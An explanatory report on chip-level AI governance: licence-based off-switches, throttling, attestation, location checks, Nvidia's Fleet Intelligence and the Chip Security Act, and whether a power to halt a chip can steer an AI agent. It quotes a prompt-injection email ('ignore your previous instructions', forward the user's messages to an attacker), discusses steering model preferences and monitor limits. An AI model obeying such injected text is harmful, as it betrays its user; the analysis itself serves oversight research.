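# Halting versus steering: what chip-level mechanisms can and cannot do to an AI agent

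## What an AI agent consists of, and who can act on which part

Hardware-level governance is the control of artificial intelligence through the chips that run it. It relies on a supply bottleneck, since advanced AI systems need large numbers of specialised processors and, as of 2023, three companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) dominated the manufacture of the most advanced logic chips. The United States has used this bottleneck since October 2022 by restricting exports of such chips to China.

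Some newer proposals would put the control inside the chip, where it would keep working after the sale. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early outline, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews a licence key. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) catalogued 20 mechanisms, from cloud companies' billing records to off-switches spread across a chip's surface, and judged that the off-switches still need research and development.

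Both works are mainly about smuggled chips, very large training runs and international treaties. But a mechanism that can stop a chip can also stop any AI system running on it for someone. How much power this gives whoever controls the mechanism depends on what the system consists of and which parts the mechanism affects.

### The parts of a working agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps on behalf of a user. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes the task or needs an answer from a human. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that handles travel expenses by reading each photographed receipt, extracting the amount and vendor, and filing the claim. If the expense system flags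 a hotel bill as too high, the agent may pause to ask whether it should look up the expense policy. In this report, words such as "choose" and "value" are shorthand for computation and imply nothing about an inner life.

**Weights.** The agent is built around a model, which consists of billions of learned numbers called weights. Together with the text the model receives, the weights determine what it produces next, including its requests to use a tool. The developer sets them in training, which shapes what the model knows and how it reasons and behaves. Few firms train the models behind widely used agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 such agents and found that nearly all relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A change to a model's weights reaches every agent that uses the new version.

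Control is looser when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter a copy. The developer cannot change those copies. For example, Underdog, a free assistant that a Californian start-up released this autumn, uses an adapted version of the published model Qwen3.8 27B, according to Infobae's *Un joven programador lanzó un asistente de IA* (2026).

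**Instructions and memory.** A model can behave differently under different instructions even when its weights stay the same. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, defines instructions as natural-language commands that set an agent's role, capabilities and limits. Memory is stored information the model can draw on, such as records of earlier conversations. The service provider usually writes the standing instructions, and the user adds requests and preferences. Either can quickly redirect the agent without changing the weights.

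A stranger can sometimes steer an agent too. Anthropic describes an email that contains the line "ignore your previous instructions" and an order to forward the user's last ten messages to an attacker. A vulnerable model may comply, because the email reaches it as text, just as the user's own requests do. Tampering with an agent's stored memory has a similar but slower effect, since the altered notes keep shaping its behaviour in later sessions.

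**The software that lets the model act.** A model on its own only produces output. The harness, another layer of software, turns that output into a sent email or a completed payment, asks for approval where the rules require it, and resumes work after an interruption. It can also greatly improve a model's results. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, reports that the old model GPT-3.5 went from 48.1% to 95.1% on HumanEval, a programming test, once engineers placed it in a loop that let it work iteratively, with no change to its weights.

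Providers control most of this layer. Of the 30 agents in the index, 23 were fully closed products and seven had a published harness or framework. Users have some control too. Anthropic, for example, lets them decide for each type of action whether the agent may always take it, must ask first, or may not take it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented button for pausing or stopping the agent for 20 of the 30, and confirmed that there was no such control in the documentation for four agents that act autonomously. On some business platforms, users could only stop all agents at once.

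Several firms can therefore be responsible for one agent. OpenAI supplies both the model and the harness of its ChatGPT Agent. By contrast, the software company HubSpot runs the platform for its Breeze agents, OpenAI supplies the models, and the business customer fills in the templates that tell each agent what to do.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, divides an agent at time *t* into its weights, θ*ₜ*, and its scaffold, Σ*ₜ*, which comprises prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Together, these determine the agent's behaviour. Neither includes the processor or the electricity. If the same θ and Σ are moved to another suitable chip, the agent behaves as before, apart from small numerical differences.

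**The chip.** The hardware determines whether the computation happens and how fast. Most agents run on chips owned by a data-centre operator, which can refuse service by suspending a customer's account. Ansari describes this as routine in the cloud business. The chip maker decides which security features the hardware contains and supplies its firmware, the low-level software that runs it. Governments have so far acted mostly at the point of sale, through export rules. Under the licensing proposals, a government or the chip maker could also act after the sale, by withholding a permission the chip needs to run at full speed or at all. Withholding it would affect every program on the chip, whoever is using it.

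**The power supply.** The electricity company and the building's operator control this layer, subject to any emergency powers the state has. Cutting the power stops the agent and everything else in the building once any backup supply runs out. Facilities already meter their electricity consumption, and sustained heavy use can be a sign of a large AI training run, but Ansari cautions that power readings alone cannot distinguish such a run from a climate simulation.

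### Halting, steering and the words in between

The holder of a chip-level mechanism is whoever controls it, which may be a chip maker, a government, or a group whose members must act together. Six terms describe what a holder, or anyone else who can act on part of the agent, might be able to do.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Make the chip stop computing, so that the agent stops running | An electricity company disconnects a flat |
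| Throttle | Make the chip run more slowly without stopping it | A mobile operator slows a customer's data after the monthly allowance runs out |
| Report | Have the chip send the holder facts about itself, such as its identity or approximate location | A smart meter sends its readings to the supplier |
| Steer | Change what the agent values or chooses, in a direction the steerer picks | An airline pays a travel agent a bonus, and she starts recommending its flights |
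| Veto | Refuse, without being able to make anything happen | One of two required signatories can block a cheque but cannot issue one alone |
| Leverage | Get someone to do something by threatening to withhold what they depend on | A garage keeps a car until the owner pays a disputed bill |

A mechanism may give someone one of these powers without the others, and reporting is the clearest case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance, includes the option of a licensing system in which the verifier has "visibility but not veto power", meaning it would learn about the chips but could not stop them.

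Throttling is closer to halting than the table suggests. Ansari cites a design in which a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its computing performance. If an agent's speed fell in proportion, a reply that used to take one minute would take an hour and forty minutes. An agent that had to answer a bank's security query within five minutes would miss the deadline, just as if it had been halted.

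Steering differs from halting because it directs the agent toward a particular outcome. The airline in the example gets more bookings on its own flights. If it could only close the travel agency for the day, it would get no bookings from the agency. Likewise, someone who can only halt an AI agent can stop it from running but can't make it write a letter or move money. Critics dispute how much of this difference remains when the holder can refuse selectively, allowing some computations and blocking others.

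Unlike the other items on the list, leverage acts on a person. The garage gets the owner to pay without altering the car. Ansari sees the same problem between states. He says the main objection to remote disablement is that it concentrates geopolitical leverage in one place, which many governments would find unacceptable.

### Shared chips and chips of one's own

Who a halt affects depends on where the agent runs. Most capable models run in data centres, where users send requests to a server that runs the model and returns the answer (Oberoi, 2026, *Meta’s latest AI model wants to live on your PC*). The provider spreads requests from many customers over many chips, so no chip belongs to a particular user, and a user's next request may go to a different one.

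This makes a chip-level halt poorly suited to targeting an individual. If the holder stops one processor, the provider can send the work elsewhere. If the holder stops all of the provider's processors, every customer loses service at once. To single out one person, the holder would need the provider's cooperation, and a cooperative provider can close that person's account without special hardware. In a data centre, then, the holder's power acts first on the provider and affects users indirectly, through whatever the provider does to keep its chips running.

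When a model runs on the user's own machine, by contrast, the chip serves one person. A halt would affect one household, and there is no provider to reroute the work. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on an ordinary PC or Mac and can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Underdog also works entirely on the user's computer. The Finnish firm Jolla sells a small home computer, the Mind2, for the same purpose. ETN's *Tekoälykisa siirtyy käyttöliittymien väliseksi* describes it handling email and drawing up reports from documents while the user decides which data the agent may see.

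According to ETN, memory, power consumption and heat limit local agents on phones, and Jolla's basic functions, tested on a model with four billion weights, need about 16 gigabytes of working memory. Underdog's founder says that his model compares well on some tests with Claude Opus 4.6, which by his account was at the frontier six months earlier. This is a vendor's claim about selected tests, and even if it holds, a user who wants the strongest model available still has to rent it. The Mind2 can also connect to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

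Existing proposals mostly target the rented kind. CNAS recommended operating licences primarily for data-centre chips and saw a possible use for "some limited mechanisms" on consumer graphics processors only if export controls were extended to them. For now, such a scheme would largely not affect a person with a local agent. If licensing were extended to home devices, their buyers would again depend on an outsider's continued goodwill, which they had wanted to escape.

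### Mara's agent

Mara, an invented user, has an agent that pays her bills, keeps her accounts, and reads and answers most of her correspondence. Because she has a chronic illness, it also files her insurance claims, renews her prescriptions and tracks which hospital still owes her which form. To do this it needs access to her medical and financial information, the kind of access that Underdog's founder regards as especially sensitive. After a few years the agent's memory holds details that Mara no longer remembers. IMDA urges organisations to guard against a similar loss, in which staff who delegate work to agents can no longer do it themselves.

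The chip that runs Mara's agent needs a new licence every day from an authority she did not choose and cannot replace. If the licence doesn't arrive, the chip stops. The proposals above don't include such an arrangement for private users, but they already contain every idea it needs. In this example, the authority controls only the licence. It cannot edit the weights, instructions or memory, and it has no access to the harness.

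Suppose the authority wants Mara to withdraw a complaint she has lodged against it. It might hope to work through the agent, so that the agent quietly leaves her next letter unsent or starts advising her to settle. Or it might write to Mara and mention that tomorrow's licence is under review. The first route depends on whether a power to halt the agent can also change what it values or chooses. The second depends only on whether that power can change what Mara does, and she could give in that same evening without any change to her agent's weights.

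## How chips can refuse to run, slow down and report their location

The chip in Mara's example, which stops when its daily licence fails to arrive, exists only in published designs. Engineers have also designed chips that slow down instead of stopping. Data centres already use chips that report their identity and, with some extra software, their location. The engineering details determine what the holder of each mechanism can learn and do.

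### An off-switch that runs on permission

The fullest public design for halting a chip is in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025). The design spreads thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each block takes over a small job that the chip needs all the time, such as adding two numbers or directing a packet of data left or right. Each block also contains a counter, called the usage allowance, and stops working when the counter reaches zero. With parts of the chip out of action, the whole computation fails.

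A licence raises the counter. Getting one takes four steps:

1. The block generates a random number 128 bits long, known as a nonce.
2. Other circuits on the chip collect the nonces from all the blocks and send them to the holder, probably by way of the chip's owner.
3. If the holder agrees to let the chip run, it signs each nonce with a private key that it stores away from the chip. The signed reply is the licence.
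4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is genuine and matches the nonce, the counter goes up.

The private key can produce signatures, while the public key can only check them, so a chip that holds only the public key cannot license itself. The nonce limits each licence to one use, because a signature on one nonce isn't valid for the next.

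This only works if the numbers practically never repeat. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, using two licences per block per day for five years, would get through about 36 trillion licences. There are 2¹²⁸ possible nonces, or roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 10⁻²⁵. (Petrie's printed working assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, which would give a tenth as many licences. Either way the risk is negligible.)

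Four rules govern the counter:

- It starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
- It rises by a specified amount when a valid licence arrives.
- It falls by one with each operation the block authorises.
- When it reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

The first rule means that a chip needs new licences after every power cut, even if the last ones arrived an hour before. The third means that the holder cannot choose exactly when the chip stops, because the counter counts operations, not hours. The holder can only decline to renew, and the chip then runs until the allowance is gone. If each block authorises a billion operations a second at full load, an allowance of 86.4 trillion lasts 24 hours on a chip that is always busy and 48 hours on one that is idle half the time.

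A holder who wanted quicker control could issue smaller allowances more often, but then a short network failure would halt chips that nobody meant to halt. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection. If the authority in Mara's example followed that advice, its refusal might not affect her agent for most of a week.

The circuitry is small. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the random-number generator adds very little, so Petrie estimates that a block needs under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Having many blocks strengthens the design because no single component decides whether the chip runs.

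### Why silence has to mean stop

Petrie's design makes a chip stop unless it keeps receiving permission to run. A remote "stop" signal would not work against an unwilling owner, who controls the chip's network connection and can block the signal. The sender may not even know where the chip is. Under Petrie's design, an owner who cuts the connection also cuts off the permissions. Railways have long used the same idea, with a pedal or handle that applies the brakes if the driver releases it, which is why it is called a dead-man's switch.

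A stop signal halts a chip only when someone decides to send it, but a dead-man's switch halts the chip unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. People who rely on the chip could therefore lose the use of it by accident, since a lost signing key or a licensing office that closes without a successor would have the same effect as a deliberate refusal.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, describes a switch that instead waits for a trigger. The chip runs normally until a trusted outside monitor sends a 64-byte encrypted message. A circuit on the chip checks the message against a stored secret key and rejects it if it repeats an earlier one. If the message is valid, the circuit disables or throttles the chip. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or a little over a microsecond at a billion cycles a second. This is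 far quicker than waiting for an allowance to run out, but the switch does nothing if the message never arrives.

The two designs guard against different opponents. Forzani worries that software safeguards sit in the same layer as the AI model they are supposed to constrain, so a capable enough adversary might get round them. The thesis therefore puts the switch below the operating system and the model, where neither has an interface to it. Petrie worries about the chip's owner. A trigger would suit a data-centre operator that wants to be able to stop its own AI system, while a licence would suit an outside authority that wants to be able to stop somebody else's.

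### What a licence tells its holder

The holder learns little from the licensing exchange. The random number, or nonce, reveals nothing about the agent's work or its user, and in Petrie's main design it doesn't identify the chip either. (One variant has no random-number generator and builds the nonce from the block's own identity number and a count of past licences.) To refuse one owner while supplying another, the holder has to know from some other source who sent each request. The holder can learn something from the volume of requests, because the allowance falls with use and an owner who asks for more licences is probably computing more.

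The key holder's power over the chip is also narrow. A valid licence adds to a counter, and without one the counter runs down. The holder can ration how much the chip computes in total by choosing the size of each allowance. Petrie explicitly requires that nobody be able to use the security blocks to leak data or manipulate computations. The design leaves open who would hold the key. Petrie mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement, and several parties could also share control of the key.

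An earlier design by Petrie, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), puts the licence check in the chip's firmware instead, so a software update could deliver it. According to the paper, existing chips could support this within a year if they already have certain fairly common security features. Petrie now considers the firmware version the quickest to introduce but vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks.

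CNAS outlined a design that would put a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from running unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where a licensing scheme applied, its operating licence was current. The power to approve firmware is greater than the power to issue licences, because new firmware can change how the chip works and a licence cannot.

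### Licences that slow a chip down

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published the design that drops an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. They call it offline licensing because the chip checks the licence itself, without needing a constant connection to the licensing authority.

Ansari notes that the scheme resembles Intel On Demand, a product already on sale that keeps some processor features locked until the customer pays to activate them. Locking features by licence is therefore ordinary commercial practice, but using it to take away performance the customer has already bought, at a third party's direction, would be new.

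A chip slowed to 1% of its normal speed, rather than stopped, can still display an error message, fetch a new licence and finish saving its work. But when many people share the chip, someone has to decide who still gets served. Suppose a data-centre chip produces 2,000 words a second for a hundred users, or 20 for each. At 1%, it produces 20 words a second in total, enough to serve one user at the old speed. The provider, rather than the licence holder, chooses that user or gives all hundred a hundredth of their former speed.

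RAND's researchers also proposed a limit on the links between chips, called "Fixed Set". Very large AI models don't fit on one chip, so engineers split them across several, which must exchange data constantly. Under Fixed Set, a chip could communicate at high speed only with a preauthorised group of chips, known as a pod. Ansari describes a proposal, which grew out of a request for comment by the US Commerce Department, to cap links outside the pod at less than one gigabyte a second. At that rate, moving 100 gigabytes of a model's weights from one chip to another takes at least 100 seconds.

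This is meant to stop people from combining many chips to train a powerful model. An agent whose model fits inside one pod would be unaffected. One that needed more chips than the pod contained would run very slowly, but this is a fixed property of the hardware that needs no renewal. The holder can only decide which chips belong together, and gets no information from the limit and has no daily decision to make. Ansari also cites a warning that progress in training models over slow connections makes the long-term value of such limits doubtful.

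### What a chip can say about itself

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or what it is running. Nvidia's H100 already supports it. Nvidia fuses a private key into each chip during manufacture, and the chip checks at startup that its firmware carries a valid signature. To request a statement, a verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip returns that number with fingerprints of its firmware and settings (short codes that change if the original changes at all), all signed with its private key. The verifier uses the signature to confirm which chip replied and the random number to confirm that the reply is new, then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones.

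If everything matches, the verifier has confirmed that the chip is genuine and is running approved firmware in an approved configuration. The check doesn't reveal which model is loaded, who is using it or what for, so attesting the chip that runs Mara's agent would reveal nothing about her prescriptions.

A more ambitious form would cover the program itself. Modern chips can run code inside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner cannot look into. In principle, a developer could use one to prove a specific fact to a regulator without revealing the model, such as that a training run stayed under a computing limit or that a safety test gave a certain result. According to Ansari, Heim and colleagues concluded that detailed checks of this kind are not yet possible without looking directly at the customer's code or data. Current systems also work only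 within a single AI chip, while the largest training runs use thousands.

Attestation alone gives a verifier no control over a chip. For anyone who fears a holder's power, the danger comes when a consequence is attached to the result. A licensing authority might refuse to sign licenses for any chip that fails to attest or that runs software it disapproves of, and the proposed guarantee processor would apply such rules automatically.

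### Working out where a chip is

A satellite receiver in a data centre is easy to move or spoof, so most proposals estimate a chip's location from the time a message takes to travel. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. The signature shows that the right chip answered, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the landmark, because no signal travels faster than light.

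In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the question left, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the landmark. Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 kilometres to this limit. The true distance is usually much smaller, since cables bend, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the limit in the example to 1,500 kilometres.

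Suppose an export licence says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. If the chip replies to the landmark by fibre in 6 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away. That rules out Shenzhen, in southern China, which is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A reply after 40 milliseconds proves very little, because the chip could be in Shenzhen or in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested network. A quick reply can show that a chip is somewhere permitted, but a slow one only gives an inspector a reason to visit. Locations near borders are also harder to verify. Hanoi lies less than 200 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need replies in under 2 milliseconds to show that a chip is in Vietnam. Using several landmarks helps, because the chip must lie where the circles set by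 their reply times overlap.

Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of "several dozen" landmarks would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run over several years. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen are more reserved in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They compare the available methods and find that pings of this kind, backed by physical inspections, are the most practical, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They expect the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but think its shortcomings have had too little attention.

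They recommend that a single body be responsible for knowing where every chip is meant to be, even after several changes of owner, and that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

Chip owners could also use such checks as evidence that their chips have not gone to a forbidden buyer, which would make compliance easier, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). The same paper treats licensing as a future option if the risks of AI development warrant it or the buyers are less trusted.

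For the user of an agent, a location check is about as harmless as attestation. The holder learns which chip answered and how far away it could be, but not whose agent is running. As with attestation, that changes if the chip must pass the check to run. Brass and Aarne describe "region locking", in which a chip stops working if the verifier cannot confirm its location. Region locking gives the holder the power to halt the chip, and a slow network could also trigger a halt.

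### Which of these exist

In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of each mechanism on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as production systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them.

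| Mechanism | What the holder learns | What the holder can cause | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switches spread across the chip | That someone wants a licence, and roughly how much they compute | A halt, once the allowance runs out | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling by licence | Much the same | A throttle or a halt | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Limits on links between chips | Nothing | Slow work by groups of chips outside the authorised pod | Speculative inside the chip; near-term for outside limits on cluster size |
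| Location by delay | Which chip answered, and its greatest possible distance | Nothing directly | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Attestation linked to a licence | The chip's identity and the state of its firmware | A throttle or a halt, if the licence lapses | Near-term on existing commercial technology; requires R&D to withstand a hostile state |
| Attestation of the program | Chosen facts about the workload | Nothing directly | Requires R&D |

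Reporting mechanisms are generally closer to use than halting ones. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, with another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Work that began in 2026 would therefore take effect in the early 2030s. Forzani's thesis includes a tested implementation, but as circuit descriptions for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, not as a manufactured chip.

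Petrie's estimate of a year for the firmware version is shorter than the other timetable because the two assume different opponents. A firmware lock might deter an ordinary company within a year, but a lock that holds against a government with its own laboratories takes much longer.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has the widest announced use of any reporting system. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as an optional service for customers who wanted to monitor large numbers of chips, and made it generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small open-source program on each server, which sends data on the chips, their links, power use and temperature to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Fleet Intelligence also attests that the firmware is approved and the configuration unaltered, according to Converge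 Digest. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can use the service without attestation.

Nvidia wrote in its original announcement that the software gives insight into a company's chips but cannot change their settings or underlying operations. In a May 2026 technical post, it called the software read-only and invited customers to check the source code. The company also said the software contains no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors, according to Converge Digest.

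On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the optional service compulsory for some customers. It announced that certain overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI, often called neoclouds, must use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they have and where, so that the US Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The company will also check customers' sites after delivery (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

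EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the location check uses server data and communication delays. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or the exact method of checking location during audits. The count of 100,000 chips shows how widely customers have installed the tool but does not measure how well it catches diversion.

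The announcement changed who must report, but nothing in it suggests that the software gained any power over the chips. Nvidia can therefore learn a good deal about a provider's machines through Fleet Intelligence but cannot use it to halt them. It could still respond to a missing or suspicious report by refusing to sell that provider more chips, although the company has disclosed no penalties for failure to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The arrangement also departs from CSET's advice, because Nvidia, which sells the chips, also runs the servers that receive the reports.

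A chip's location is only part of the information the US government wants, because a company in China can rent chips that never leave Malaysia. To address this, a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires an export licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The licence is a legal permission for the sale, and the chip itself does not check for it.

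### The Chip Security Act

American legislation has so far made the same distinction between reporting and halting. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as introduced would have required chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Performance thresholds define these categories, so ordinary home computers fall outside them.

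The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post by someone who admits to having no legal training, quotes the central passages. The bill defines a chip security mechanism broadly, covering software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The duty it creates is narrower, in that the Commerce Secretary must, within a year of enactment, require a mechanism on covered chips sent abroad "that enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted".

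A chip can satisfy that duty without being able to stop itself, because the quoted text requires a way to find out where chips have gone and does not require a kill switch. It also applies only to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it does not cover a chip that an American buys and uses in the United States.

Even location reporting may involve no new technology. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the drafted options as inspections, declarations by the company and location pings. The Commerce Department would choose among them, and Rehman objects that it could settle for inspections at regular intervals, which give the owner time to prepare.

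People have disagreed about whether the ping option is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand, but it agrees with CSET's findings and became easier to believe later in November, when Nvidia told its overseas customers to install a location-checking tool.

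The bill is now close to becoming law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved its inclusion in the annual defence bill on 3 December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, and that the text had barely changed. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The version Eastland describes would require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad.

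Foster had earlier wanted to go further. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he was preparing a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips, much as the Chip Security Act does, and rules to prevent chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under the export controls. The startup rules would put a halting mechanism into American law, though a weaker one than Petrie's, because a chip that checks for permission only when it starts would keep running after the permission lapsed, until somebody switched it off or it had to restart.

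## The case that a power to halt is not a power to steer

The halting designs described so far control whether a chip computes, but none of them gives it anything to compute. On one view, the authority in Mara's example therefore has no influence over her agent's judgement. It can stop the agent on Tuesday, but when the agent resumes on Wednesday, it has the same priorities as before. The argument for this view rests on how an agent acquires its priorities and on a theorem from computer security about what anyone can achieve by watching a program and stopping it.

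### Where an agent's choices come from

Engineers can push a model's choices in a direction they pick by changing its weights, its instructions or its internal state while it runs. Researchers did all three in experiments published in 2026.

To change the weights, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small published model, to hold a particular attitude to financial risk. They described the attitude with a formula that gives each investment portfolio a score:

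V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation (how much the return varies) and β is the degree of risk aversion. Suppose a safe portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 5%, and a risky one returns 6% with a standard deviation of 20%. In percentage points, R is 50 for the safe portfolio and 436 for the risky one. At β = 0.0001, the risky portfolio scores 5.96 and the safe one 5.00. At β = 0.0045, the safe portfolio scores higher, with 4.78 against 4.04.

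Buchanan and Foster trained one copy of the model towards each of these two values of β. Each practice question offered two portfolios, A and B, and the training adjusted the weights until the model's relative preference for A matched the one the formula implied. They then asked new questions and inferred β from the model's scores for the two answers, recovering 0.000087 and 0.004560. The lower figure misses its target by 13% and the higher by about 1%, which are small errors compared with the 45-fold difference between the targets. The test was narrow, though, because it covered only portfolios and the model answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

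Instructions can produce a similar change. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a cautious character who values an even chance of winning $100 at about $38, and so prefers a sure $40. All four models they tested readily followed the description when it was in the prompt. The researchers then trained each model to respond the same way without it. Two Gemma models nearly matched their prompted versions, while two Qwen models learned less of the behavior. Even so, on altered versions of the test, the best Qwen copies made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for copies trained directly on the original test's format. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate reward, which was unintended.

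The preference can be quite arbitrary. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the model gpt-oss-20b learned to pick certain cheeses and American companies almost every time, though it had rarely picked them before.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) changed how the model Qwen 2.5-7B played economic games without changing its weights or prompt. They first had it answer 50 moral dilemmas under generous and selfish instructions and recorded the numbers that passed between its layers. Subtracting the average selfish pattern from the average generous one gave them a list of numbers representing a direction for altruism. While the model played, they added this list, scaled up or down, at the 20th of its 28 layers. In a game where the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another player, its average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55.

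Pushing towards selfishness worked poorly, and very strong pushes in either direction made the answers less coherent. Other attempts at steering have failed. *AgentHabit* (2026) trained Gemma 4 12B on records of how Claude Opus carried out tasks. Gemma's similarity to Opus went from 0.604 to 0.601 under one training method and to 0.607 under another, neither a statistically significant change. The researchers had full access to the weights and good examples to train on, but the agent's habits barely changed, so steering also requires a method that makes the computation follow the steerer's aim.

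### What a licence check can tell apart

A licence does not direct an agent toward a particular outcome. Petrie's usage allowance counts operations such as additions, whatever they are for. It counts the additions that produce a letter pressing Mara's complaint the same way as those that produce a letter withdrawing it. While the allowance lasts, every addition gives the same result as it would on a chip without security blocks.

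The licence that the holder sends to the chip only tops up a counter and contains nothing about what the model should prefer. To steer a model, by contrast, Sun and Zhang had to add a specific list of numbers at a suitable layer, and Buchanan and Foster had to work out a target for every practice question.

A key holder might sign for some blocks and refuse others, hoping to distort the chip's arithmetic in a useful way. In Petrie's main design, the random numbers are anonymous, so the holder could not tell which circuits to target. Even in the variant whose numbers identify each block, the holder would still have to find a way to make the agent more inclined to settle complaints by disabling adders.

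A more realistic worry is that a chip departs from its published design. Petrie lists a hardware backdoor, inserted during design or manufacture, among the threats, and proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. The power to halt a chip is separate from the power to steer it only if the chip matches its published design and whoever can halt it cannot also approve new firmware.

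### What watching and stopping can guarantee

The authority would have a much better instrument if it could monitor each step the agent was about to take, understand it, and stop the agent just before. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the Cornell computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the limits of any such monitor. He treated each run of a program as a sequence of steps and a security policy as a rule that declares some runs unacceptable. The monitor watches the run and ends it if the next step would break the rule. Firewalls and most of the protection built into operating systems work this way.

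Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- It judges each run on its own, without reference to other runs the program might have had.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it. The monitor cannot see the future, so it cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps. Otherwise there would be no moment at which to intervene.

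Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they have the form "this never happens". Formally, any run that breaks a safety property has a finite beginning whose every continuation also breaks it. A liveness property has the form "this eventually happens". Formally, any finite beginning can continue into a run that satisfies it. A monitor that can only watch and stop a run therefore cannot enforce any liveness property except the trivial one that every run satisfies.

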